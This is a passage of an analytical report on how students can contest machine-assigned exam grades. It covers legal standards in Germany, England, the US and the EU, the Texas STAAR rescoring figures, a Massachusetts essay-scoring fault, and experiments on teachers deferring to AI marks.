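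Whether a marker is wrong to give an unlisted answer no marks depends mainly on the wording of the mark scheme. If the scheme tells markers to credit any valid method, as AQA's does in mathematics, a marker who gives no marks for a valid method has not followed it. If the scheme lists only dynastic and religious causes and allows no others, a marker who gives no marks for citing a shortage of credit has followed it correctly. The fault is then in the scheme, and a review that checks the marking against that scheme is unlikely to correct it. A German court could rule that the scheme itself was wrong.

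University students in England and Wales face a broader exclusion. They can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgement. *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a Wonkhe commentary by Jim Dickinson, reports that the OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A decision does not qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can therefore consider whether the university followed its own procedures and treated the student fairly, but not, for example, whether a shortage of credit is a good explanation for a war. The courts take a similar position.

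### Deference to teachers in the United States

American courts defer even more to academic judgment. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), a student on a six-year medical programme failed an important national exam with the lowest score in the programme's history. The university dismissed him without letting him retake it, although it had given other students a second attempt. The Supreme Court ruled for the university, holding that judges may override an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

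In *Susan M. v. New York Law School* (1990), New York's highest court applied similar restraint to individual grades. A law school had dismissed a student for low marks, and she complained, among other things, that a professor had unreasonably given her no credit for an exam essay. The court declined to examine this complaint because it concerned the substance of the professor's assessment. A student would have had to show something like bad faith or an irrational decision. Most American students who contest grades do so through their university's own procedure, and many of these procedures also consider only grades that are arbitrary or break the announced rules.

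The history essay shows how far the tests differ. Suppose the grader gives it 3 marks out of 6 and a panel of historians would give it 5.

| Who decides | What the student has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| German court, in a professional exam | The credit explanation is defensible and well argued, and the examiner treated it as wrong | The examiners must regrade the essay, but the student may lose if they faulted only the missing causes |
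| English exam board | No reasonable marker who applied the mark scheme could have given a 3 | The mark rises if the mark scheme allows other valid causes, but probably stands if it doesn't |
| OIA, for a university in England or Wales | The university broke its procedures or acted unfairly | The OIA does not decide whether the explanation is sound |
| American court | The grade was irrational or in bad faith, or nobody used professional judgement | The grade almost certainly stands |

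The German test is the best of the four for this student because courts ask experts about the answer itself. But it is slow and expensive, and courts can apply it only where an exam leaves a clear record of why the student lost marks. An exam board couldn't use it for every disputed essay. The English test is cheaper, but it protects original answers only as well as the mark scheme does.

### Whether a machine's mark is academic judgement

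All of these bodies defer to graders for reasons that assume the grader is a human expert. Dickinson argues that a British university that lets AI mark work may lose the protection it now gets from academic judgement. Although students can't dispute an expert's view of their work, they can still dispute whether an expert decided the mark, because that is a question of fact and the OIA can investigate it.

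Dickinson supports this with a 2025 case in which an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA accepted that the marker's own description of the process could outweigh the result of an AI detection tool. But if AI is an official part of the marking process, the marker can no longer give the same account.

Universities usually reply that an academic checks the machine's mark and signs it off, so the judgement remains the academic's. This is a stronger legal argument than Dickinson allows. Academics already rely on assistants' first marks, and a German second examiner can simply write "agreed" under the first examiner's reasons, as Rozek and the Würzburg court confirm. An academic who reads the essay, considers the proposed mark and accepts it has formed an expert view.

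The reply fails if the academic doesn't read the essay properly. Wonkhe cites Williamson's point that there is no efficiency gain if a human properly reviews every response. A university that adopts AI marking to save time therefore has an incentive to make the check superficial. If the system's log shows that a lecturer approved 60 essays in ten minutes, the lecturer's signature is weak evidence of expert judgement. Even a conscientious reviewer may lean towards a mark already on the screen.

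A university might also reply that the expert's judgement went into the rubric and the prompt. This defence works well when the machine only applies decisions an expert has already made. Nobody thinks a multiple-choice score lacks academic authority because a scanner read the answers, since an academic decided in advance how to treat every option. The defence is weakest for sound but unusual answers, because if the rubric's author did not foresee an answer, no expert has decided what it deserves.

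The American and German rules would raise similar problems. Under *Ewing*, a court can intervene if nobody exercised professional judgement. That is very hard to prove against a professor, but if a machine's mark became final without review, the student might only have to show how the system worked. In Germany, the Federal Administrative Court's 2018 decision describes grading as a task only for the appointed examiners, who must do it independently. The duty to reconsider also requires examiners to question their own reasoning. If a machine graded the script, no examiner has reasoning to reconsider, and running the model again is not the same as a person responding to an objection.

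A student who wins this argument doesn't automatically get a better grade. The most likely remedy is for a qualified person to mark the work properly, and that person may give it the same grade.

### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker for regulated qualifications in England does not comply with its rules, according to *Exams*, a report in the education magazine Tes. Ofqual's reasons were that the rules require human judgement and that bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. It confirmed the position in a 2024 policy paper.

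The prohibition relies on Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which is quoted in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, guidance from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications. Because the definition includes reviewing, AI can't be the only reviewer of a disputed mark either. According to the guidance, the rule also applies when a school or college marks the work itself.

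It is less clear how much a person has to do. Williamson's summary says that AI must not be the "sole mechanism" for determining a mark, but her introduction says that using it as a "sole or primary marker" would break the rules. Under the first wording, AI could mark everything as long as a person had some real part in the decision, but under the second, a brief human check would not be enough. Williamson describes several arrangements, from a human second marker for every answer to experts who only monitor statistics across the whole exam. She leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires, and calls this a key regulatory question.

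Ofqual is more open to AI that checks human marking. Tes reports that AQA planned to compare AI marks with those of senior markers for this purpose. This can help a student if the AI flags a script that a human may have marked wrongly and another person then reads it. But the AI could also flag an unusual answer that the human marked correctly, and the second reader would then start out suspecting that the mark is too high.

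Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. He also expressed doubts about how the present appeals system, in which a student can request a second human review, would work with AI marking.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

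Students in the European Union have some rights regardless of how their country's law defines a wrong grade. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A grade that bars someone from a profession clearly has such effects, while a mark on a weekly exercise probably doesn't.

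The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A university would struggle to rely on consent, because a student who needs the degree is hardly free to refuse. A university that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the student obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated grading must contain suitable safeguards.

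The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 made it harder to argue that a lecturer's signature takes an AI system's grade outside Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying a loan, and a bank then refused her one. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in her protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't refused anything.

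The nearest equivalent in education is a company that supplies machine marks to a university that nearly always adopts them. Under the Court's reasoning, the company's mark could count as the decision, even if a lecturer signed it. If the university runs the grader itself, *SCHUFA* applies less directly, and the question is whether the lecturer really influenced the result. The judgment concerned credit, so applying it to grades is an inference, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to loans.

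In UK law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that permit most solely automated decisions, provided that people can make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Exam boards still can't let AI mark alone, because a separate Ofqual rule forbids it, but Ofqual's rules for school and vocational qualifications don't apply to universities.

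### Access to scripts and reasons

To contest a grade, a student has to see the work and find out why it lost marks. The Court of Justice considered access to exam scripts in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for a copy of his script, but the accountancy institute refused, saying it wasn't personal data. The Court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, so the right of access can apply to them. Rozek reports that German candidates can now demand a free copy of their exam scripts and the examiners' assessments under the GDPR. In Britain, a statute exempts candidates' exam answers from the right of access, but not the examiners' comments.

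*Nowak* also shows the limits of data protection law as a way to appeal. People can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the Court said that a candidate can't use this right to correct wrong answers after the exam. The right would apply if, for instance, the exam body had mixed up two scripts or lost some pages. It isn't meant to settle a student's complaint that an essay was read correctly but undervalued.

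For an automated decision, the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

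This kind of explanation could be useful in an appeal. For the history essay, the explanation might be that it would have received a 5 if it had included a paragraph on religious causes. The student would then know that the grader had treated the list of causes as exhaustive and could argue that the list was too narrow. An LLM's written rationale might not meet the Court's standard, because it may not reflect how the LLM reached the mark. The provider might have to run the altered essay through the grader and report the result.

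### Grading under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers of such systems must, among other things, manage risks, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow effective human oversight. A school or university that uses one must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on the system's output.

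The Act excludes some systems used in grading from the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task. Its preamble gives the example of a program that checks, after a teacher has graded, whether the grades depart from the teacher's usual pattern and points out possible inconsistencies. Ofqual encourages similar quality control. An LLM that proposes a mark for an essay would be much harder to exempt, even if a teacher makes the final decision, because its output directly influences the grade.

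Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school or university must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a university couldn't avoid it by having a lecturer sign off the mark. But it gives no right to a new grade, and an explanation that "the essay did not discuss the listed causes" might satisfy it without showing whether that list was reasonable.

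The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the main ones for this class of system to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so a student probably can't rely on it before then. Until then, a student in the EU who wants a machine's mark explained has to use the GDPR or the exam's own rules.

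## What rescoring of machine-graded exams has shown

A Texas school that doubts a machine's score on a student's essay can pay for a person to rescore it, without having to meet any legal test for error. If the new score is higher, the student keeps it. Schools requested more than 64,000 rescores after the spring 2026 reading tests. The state and its critics both cite the results, and both have drawn conclusions that the figures don't support.

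### How an essay moves through the Texas system

Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) every year from third grade (age eight or nine) to eighth grade, and in certain high school courses. Most have to pass five of the high school tests to graduate, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), and the state uses the results to rate every school from A to F. Since a redesign in spring 2023, every reading test has included an essay about a passage, which earns up to 3 points for organising and developing ideas and up to 2 for correct language.

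People scored all the essays that spring. In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency introduced an automated scoring engine for answers written in English, estimating that using people alone would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the system works. The agency trains the engine on human-marked answers from a trial of the question, about 3,000 of them according to The Texas Tribune. It then tests the engine on answers it hasn't processed, and requires it to agree with human markers as often as the markers agree with each other.

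In the real exam, the scorer marks every answer first, and at least a quarter of the answers then go to people, whose marks replace the scorer's. Some of these answers are a random sample, which the agency uses to check the scorer. Others go to a person when the scorer has low confidence in its mark, often because the answer falls between two scores. The scorer also passes on text that looks unusual, such as answers that mostly repeat themselves or contain words that didn't occur in the training answers.

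An agency official told the Tribune in April 2024 that the system doesn't penalise students who give unique answers. This is probably truer of unusual words than of unusual ideas. An essay full of slang should be sent to a person, but if an essay makes an unexpected argument in ordinary words, the machine may give it a low mark with high confidence and not send it to a person.

After the results come out, a parent or the school district can dispute a score, but only the district's testing staff can file the request. A person then scores the answer again. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the score can rise or stay the same but can't fall, and that the agency charges $50 if the score doesn't rise. The principal of a Dallas high school where most families have low incomes thought few parents would risk the $50, so his students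 relied on the district to request rescores. The district of Arlington spent over $200,000 on more than 4,000 rescores, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

### The rise in zeros

Complaints began in December 2023 with the first test that the machine scored, when more students than before got a zero for their written answers. Most students who take the December test are repeating it after a low score, but in Lewisville some high school students take it then for the first time, and the superintendent there also reported a "drastic increase" in zeros. The agency attributed the statewide rise to retesting students performing differently from first-time test takers, and to the redesigned test allowing a zero for an answer that lacks coherent structure or evidence. Before the redesign, only students who wrote nothing scorable got a zero.

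The complaints grew after the spring 2024 tests. In Dallas, 45% to 50% of students got a zero, depending on grade level. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update* gives statewide figures for the two high school English tests.

| | Spring 2023 (people marked everything) | Spring 2024 (machine marked first) |
|---|---|---|
| English I: zero on the essay | 25% | 40% |
| English I: passed the test | 71% | 67% |
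| English II: zero on the essay | 25% | 31% |
| English II: passed the test | 74% | 74% |

An agency spokesperson told NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, that the increase in zeros was unrelated to automated scoring and attributed it to the new rubric, under which even a grammatically perfect essay gets a zero if it is off topic. The rubric explains why human markers gave a quarter of students a zero in spring 2023, but it was already in force then, so it can't explain the rise to 40% a year later.

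The agency gives a better explanation in its slides: some essay questions are harder than others. This is plausible, and the steady pass rate in English II somewhat supports it. But both the questions and the scorer changed between the two tests, so the totals can't show how much each change contributed.

Several school districts sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on these tests. A trial court sided with them, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). Experts on the state's advisory committee had testified that automated scoring was valid. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, said the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement. The districts called no expert of their own, and the court held that administrators' doubts about surprising results were not evidence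 that the tests were unreliable.

The court had to decide only whether the education commissioner had exceeded his powers, so its ruling doesn't establish that the machine marked accurately. Texas law doesn't specify whether people or machines should grade the tests. The districts had also asked for data on essay scores and past rescores. A dissenting judge would have let them pursue some of it, but the majority refused.

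### How many scores went up

In spring 2024, Texas received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on reading tests. The number has grown quickly since then (Dallas Morning News and Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tests taken | over 3 million | over 3.2 million |
| Rescore requests | about 21,600 | 64,489 |
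| Scores raised | nearly 6,200 | over 13,300 |
| Share of requests that succeeded | 28% | 21% |
| Share of all reading tests raised | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The 2025 figures date from the end of July, when the agency was still reviewing requests. Scores rose more often in some districts than in the state as a whole. In Dallas, 35% of the 5,420 tests submitted in 2025 received higher scores, after about 43% of more than 4,600 answers the year before. The 2024 Dallas total exceeds the state's own count for that spring, so the two must count different things. Dallas may have included other subjects or test dates. Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students, submitted 79 tests, and 37% went up. Third-grade scores rose far more often than those of any other grade, on about 70% of the tests submitted statewide and 85% of the roughly 450 from Dallas.

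Rescoring raised 22 of 59 scores at one Dallas high school, which turned seven fails in English into passes. One of those students could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team, and others avoided remedial English. CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six Arlington schools moved up a letter grade after the district contested its writing scores.

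Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said after the second year of results, "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern." The agency replied to Alpine's superintendent that writing scores naturally vary no matter who assigns them, and that districts mostly submit tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of going up.

### Why a high success rate doesn't prove bias

The agency's reply is stronger than it may sound, because a machine with no bias could have produced the 21% success rate seen in Texas in 2026. Suppose markers vary enough that a second reading would raise 20% of scores and lower another 20%. If only the rises count, 20% of requests will succeed. This doesn't prove that chance explains the Texas results.

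The share of rescored essays whose scores rise can be much higher when teachers select which essays to submit. In a hypothetical case, teachers read 1,000 essays marked by an unbiased machine, and a second marker would raise the scores of 200 of them. The teachers identify these imperfectly, requesting rescores for 120 of them and for 80 of the other 800. Scores then rise for 60% of the rescored essays, compared with 20% if all 1,000 were rescored.

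| | Essays | Requests | Successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second marker would give more | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| A second marker would give the same or less | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) |

Three-fifths of the requests succeed, even though the machine is as likely to mark too high as too low. An unbiased machine and a district that chooses carefully could easily produce Dallas's rates of 35% and 43%. Getting a similar result two years running doesn't strengthen the case that the machine is biased, because the district selected its tests both times.

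The statewide trend also suggests that districts submitted their most promising cases first. Requests tripled between 2025 and 2026, and the success rate fell. The roughly 43,000 additional requests led to about 7,100 more score increases, a rate of 17%. But the tests and the students also changed, which could explain the decline.

State officials make the opposite mistake when they cite how few scores changed in total. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, reports that scores changed on under 0.5% of written answers in the 2026 reading tests. Nearly all the other answers kept their scores because nobody asked for a rescore. Dallas and Arlington, two of about 1,200 districts, submitted nearly 9,800 tests for rescoring in 2025, which could be almost half the state's total. Even if a second marker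 would have raised 20% of all scores in Texas, the state would still have reported that 0.2% changed that year.

Menchaca reports that, of the scores that rose on rescoring in 2026, the machine had given 58% and people had given 42%. The machine scores roughly three-quarters of written answers, so it would have given about 75% of the scores that rose if its scores were as likely to rise as people's. Per answer marked, a human's score was therefore about twice as likely to rise as the machine's.

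That counts against the claim that the machine is unusually harsh, but doesn't disprove it. People mark the borderline and unusual answers that the machine refers to them, and a second marker is most likely to disagree about those. The figures also don't show how many requests in each group failed. If districts mostly chose human-marked answers for rescoring, that alone could explain the difference.

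### How reviews of human marking turn out in England

English exam boards are a useful comparison because people do the marking and a review can lower a mark as well as raise it. According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), schools requested reviews of 2.9% of the about 17.5 million exam papers and pieces of coursework from summer 2025.

| Result of the review | GCSE | AS and A level |
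|---|---|---|
| Mark rose | 26% | 30% |
| No change | 63% | 56% |
| Mark fell | 11% | 14% |

English schools that challenge a human's mark succeed about as often as Texas schools that request a rescore. The comparison is rough. An English exam paper usually contains many questions, which gives a reviewer more chances to change something, but English reviewers are allowed to correct only marking errors, so these figures leave out many differences of opinion. Still, a success rate of 21% or 28% doesn't show whether a machine or a person gave the original marks.

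In England, challenged marks rise more than twice as often as they fall. Schools can see marked GCSE scripts before deciding what to challenge and will naturally pick marks that look too low, so this needn't mean that examiners are too strict. The effect on grades is even more one-sided. About 24% of challenged GCSE grades went up, and fewer than 0.1% went down. Schools most often challenged a grade 3, one below the grade 4 that many courses and jobs require. Presumably many of those students had just missed a 4, so a few extra marks could raise their grade, while losing a few would rarely lower it.

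Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, notes that 38.8% of reviewed marks changed and asks how many errors remain among the 97.1% that nobody reviewed. We can't estimate that number from the reviewed marks. Applying the same rate to the rest would give about 6.6 million undiscovered errors, but that would be right only if schools had picked papers at random, and the GCSE figures suggest they didn't. When the number of reviews fell by 11.5% in 2025, the share of challenged grades that changed rose from 22.4% to 24.2%, probably because schools dropped their weakest challenges first.

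Success rates also differ greatly between papers. Reviews changed the mark in 76% of cases on one GCSE economics paper and in 11% on a GCSE history paper. A 70% rate on a single Texas test therefore does not by itself prove that a machine made mistakes.

The third-grade results in Dallas are harder to dismiss because the changes were so large. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. By comparison, the average change to a whole paper in the most frequently challenged GCSE subjects was about one mark. Two markers applying the same rubric to an eight-year-old's essay shouldn't often differ by 4 points out of 10, so third-grade scoring in 2025 probably had a systematic problem.

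The machine may be at fault, but the original markers and the people who rescored the essays may also have understood the rubric differently. A 2026 result suggests that the machine isn't the only problem. ATPE's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from a Texas teachers' association, reports that no third-grader received full credit for the essay that spring. People mark at least a quarter of the answers in each grade, so if that system worked as described, they didn't give anyone full marks either.

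### Corrections that didn't depend on a request

Texas now rescores some essays without waiting for a request. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic hand rescoring from the 2027–28 school year. The agency started in December 2025. It rescores the essay if a student's total on a STAAR reading test is within one point of the next performance level. STAAR has four levels, and the lowest is a fail.

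This removes the $50 risk and no longer leaves the decision to the district. It doesn't help a student who loses 4 points on an essay and ends up further from the boundary. It is also one-sided, because students who reached a level by a single lucky point don't get a second reading. That seems reasonable for a test students need to graduate, since a mistaken fail harms a student more than a mistaken pass. But the pass rate will rise a little even if the original marks were unbiased, so the rise alone won't show that the machine's scores were too low.

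Automatic rescores could provide much better evidence than requested rescores, because a fixed rule picks the essays rather than someone who thinks the score is too low. For the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency (2026) promised each district a report with the original and updated scores. If the agency pooled these reports and included any cases where the second marker gave a lower score, it would have a fair estimate of how often a person disagrees with the first score near a boundary.

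An even larger correction came in September 2026, to "text entries", in which the student types a word, number or short phrase. The essay scorer hadn't marked any of these answers, and the error was in the original rules for accepting them, which had been too narrow. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit on their reading tests, 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams that the agency reviewed. Five districts and nine schools received higher ratings as a result.

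Every year, the agency's content specialists review each different answer that students typed and decide which ones deserve credit. If the correct answer is "first", for example, they may also accept "ferst". Sometimes they find an alternative that the question's author missed. In one seventh-grade question about point of view, they also accepted "limited", because "third-person limited" is another name for the third-person subjective point of view.

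This review helped about twice as many students as all the successful rescore requests that year, and nobody had to pay or complain. When the list of accepted answers is wrong, correcting it and rescoring everyone is more effective than waiting for individual requests. This is practical for short answers because thousands of students type the same thing, so one decision settles many cases. It is harder for essays because no two are the same, although a reviewer could still look for essays that share an argument the scoring guide doesn't list.

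In Massachusetts, a teacher's complaint led to a similar correction for essays on the state's 2025 school tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com report. The teacher, who works in Lowell, noticed odd scores in the preliminary results in mid-July. Two essays seemed to be off by one and two points, and a third had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others. It found that a temporary technical fault had produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. It had resolved the problem by early August.

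Unlike the Texas figures, this is a clear case of machine error, because the contractor traced the wrong scores to a fault. That finding did not depend on how many complaints succeeded. Someone who read the essays noticed the problem. A district looking only at its overall results could easily have missed it, because there were only about ten faulty scores per affected district on average.

### What a random blind re-mark would settle

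The agency could test whether the Texas scorer is too harsh by having people re-mark 1,000 randomly chosen machine-marked essays without seeing the first score, which might influence them. It would then count how many scores rose and how many fell. If the machine is unbiased and 400 scores change, about 200 should rise and 200 should fall. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √400, or 20, so chance alone would produce a difference of more than 40 only about one time in 20. If 250 scores rose and 150 fell, the difference would be 100, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

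Repeating the exercise on 1,000 randomly chosen essays that people marked first would show whether human markers have the same fault. The sample should exclude essays that the machine had passed on as difficult. To explain the zeros or the third-grade results, the agency would need a separate sample for each test. Even several such samples would add little work for a state that handled more than 64,000 rescore requests in one year.

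The agency may already have done much of this work, since it sends a random sample of machine-marked answers to people during every exam. It told The Austin Chronicle (*Making the Grade*, 2026) that if the machine doesn't match human scoring well enough, the agency stops to reprogram it and rescores every affected answer. Publishing how scores in this sample rose and fell, grade by grade, would do more to settle the dispute than another year of rescore requests. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, told the newspaper that the rescores worried him but weren't decisive evidence. He was more concerned about monitoring over time, because "People stop checking." Government Technology reports that New Jersey has been moving away from having both a machine and a person score each piece of writing, which leaves fewer scores to compare.

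A random re-mark wouldn't fully answer the Texas appeals court's objection that a rescore shows whether the machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" If human markers all overlook the same thing, a re-mark by people won't reveal it.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare faults. A random sample of 1,000 Massachusetts essays would have included only about two of the 1,400 with wrong scores. The teacher in Lowell found three suspicious scores by reading her own students' work.

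## Whether human reviewers correct a machine's grade

Most safeguards for machine grading rely on a person who can review and change the grade. English exam rules and European law both call for some form of human review, and students who appeal usually hope to get it. Human reviewers do change machine marks, as the Texas rescores showed, but they may judge the work differently if they see the machine's mark before forming a view.

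### A wrong mark shown to 1,339 teachers

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers would correct an obviously wrong mark, and whether it mattered who they were told had given it. In an online experiment, 1,339 working teachers across Greece each saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI system had. In fact the researchers had chosen the mark themselves, and it was always wrong.

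The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. A computer randomly assigned each teacher one version and one label, and the teachers entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The researchers measured the remaining error with the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one in either direction:

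grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the harsh 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 has a gap of 1.

| Version | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 instead of 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 instead of 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

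Teachers left more of the harsh error uncorrected when they believed an AI had made it. After adjustment for subject, county and characteristics such as age and experience, the AI label widened the gap by 0.302 points, or 22% of the average gap for a colleague's mark. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Both are reasonable estimates because the labels were randomly assigned, but the paper's abstract gives only the larger percentage.

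For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the effects for harsh and lenient marks differ significantly when they analyse all the teachers together. The headline of Monash University's news item, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad, since the experiment found extra deference only towards harsh marks.

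To see how large the effect is, suppose every teacher in the harsh version had either kept the 5 or raised it to 8. The averages would then imply that 46% kept a colleague's mark and 53% kept the AI's. The difference of seven percentage points would matter to students, but it would also matter that 46% kept a colleague's mark when they could see that four of the five answers were correct.

### Why teachers may have accepted the harsh mark

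After entering their own mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the label's effect on the gap worked through each rating. It multiplied the label's effect on the rating by the rating's effect on the gap.

In the harsh version, the ability rating explained 0.218 points, or 73%, of the label's total effect, and the responsibility rating explained 0.143 points, or 47%. The shares total more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the analysis took each one separately. The other three ratings explained no significant part of the effect. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let a strict AI mark stand when they see the system as competent and accountable.

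This explanation is the weakest part of the paper. Teachers rated the grader after choosing a mark, so those who had just left the 5 unchanged had a reason to call the grader competent. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more competent than the AI in both versions, though the difference was smaller in the harsh one. If so, it is hard to see how the AI label could have widened the gap by making the grader seem more competent.

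### What the experiment leaves open

The list of correct answers removed the hardest part of grading. Someone reviewing the history essay that blames a war on a shortage of credit has no such list to check the argument against. Without one, reviewers might rely more on the machine's mark or more on their own judgement. The AI label had a larger estimated effect among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points, which hints at the first possibility, but the researchers urge caution about differences between subgroups.

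Each teacher also judged only one script, so the experiment can't show how people review after hours of marking, or after they have found several of the machine's mistakes. No student had appealed, so it also didn't test whether an appeal makes reviewers more willing to change a mark. It might well do so, because the reviewer would know that someone thinks the mark is wrong and, if the appeal is a good one, where.

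The experiment shows that an AI label can strengthen anchoring, the influence of a mark already seen on the next person's mark, when the first mark is harsh. It doesn't measure the whole influence, because every teacher saw the 5 and nobody knows what they would have given without it. Some may simply have thought that the work deserved a 7. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, have registered a follow-up that includes teachers who see no suggested mark and others who see an AI mark with a short explanation.

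The researchers also registered the original experiment in advance, which limits their freedom to choose an analysis for its striking result. But the public part of the plan, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes only a human group and an AI group, with 300 teachers in each, and doesn't mention harsh and lenient versions. Part of the registration isn't public, so the division may appear there. The division matters because the harsh and lenient versions gave opposite results, and across all 1,339 teachers the AI label widened the average gap by only about 0.04 points before adjustment.

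*Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026) provides some more direct evidence that a machine's number can affect a teacher's mark. In the experiment, 214 university teachers marked the same paper. An invented report said that the paper was either 7% or 87% AI-written, and teachers who saw the higher figure gave lower marks. That is partly reasonable, since a student who didn't write a paper deserves less credit for originality. But these teachers also rated the paper lower for logical structure, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. The experiment used a single paper and a detection report rather than a grade, so it shows that anchoring can happen but not how strongly a machine's grade would anchor a reviewer.

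### When a correction takes effort

A reviewer who agrees with a machine's mark can often approve it with a click, while one who disagrees has to work out a different mark and perhaps justify it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how that extra work affected 2,784 online workers. The workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. All of them had to say whether each figure was correct, and half also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

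The workers who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A student whose mark is too low is harmed by the missed errors and gains nothing when reviewers reject fewer correct marks, and an exam board that looked only at accuracy could miss this. If a board requires reasons for changing a mark but not for keeping it, its reviewers may well behave the same way.

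The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see the mistake, they caught only 31%. A wrongly rejected argument is probably most like these conceptual errors, because a reviewer can't recognise the mistake without understanding the argument. Subject experts should do better than online workers, but the pattern suggests that human review is least reliable for defensible answers that a machine has rejected, which are the ones that most need it.

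A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no effect, though larger incentives might still help. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited them. But workers who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall.

### How distrust and deference can coexist

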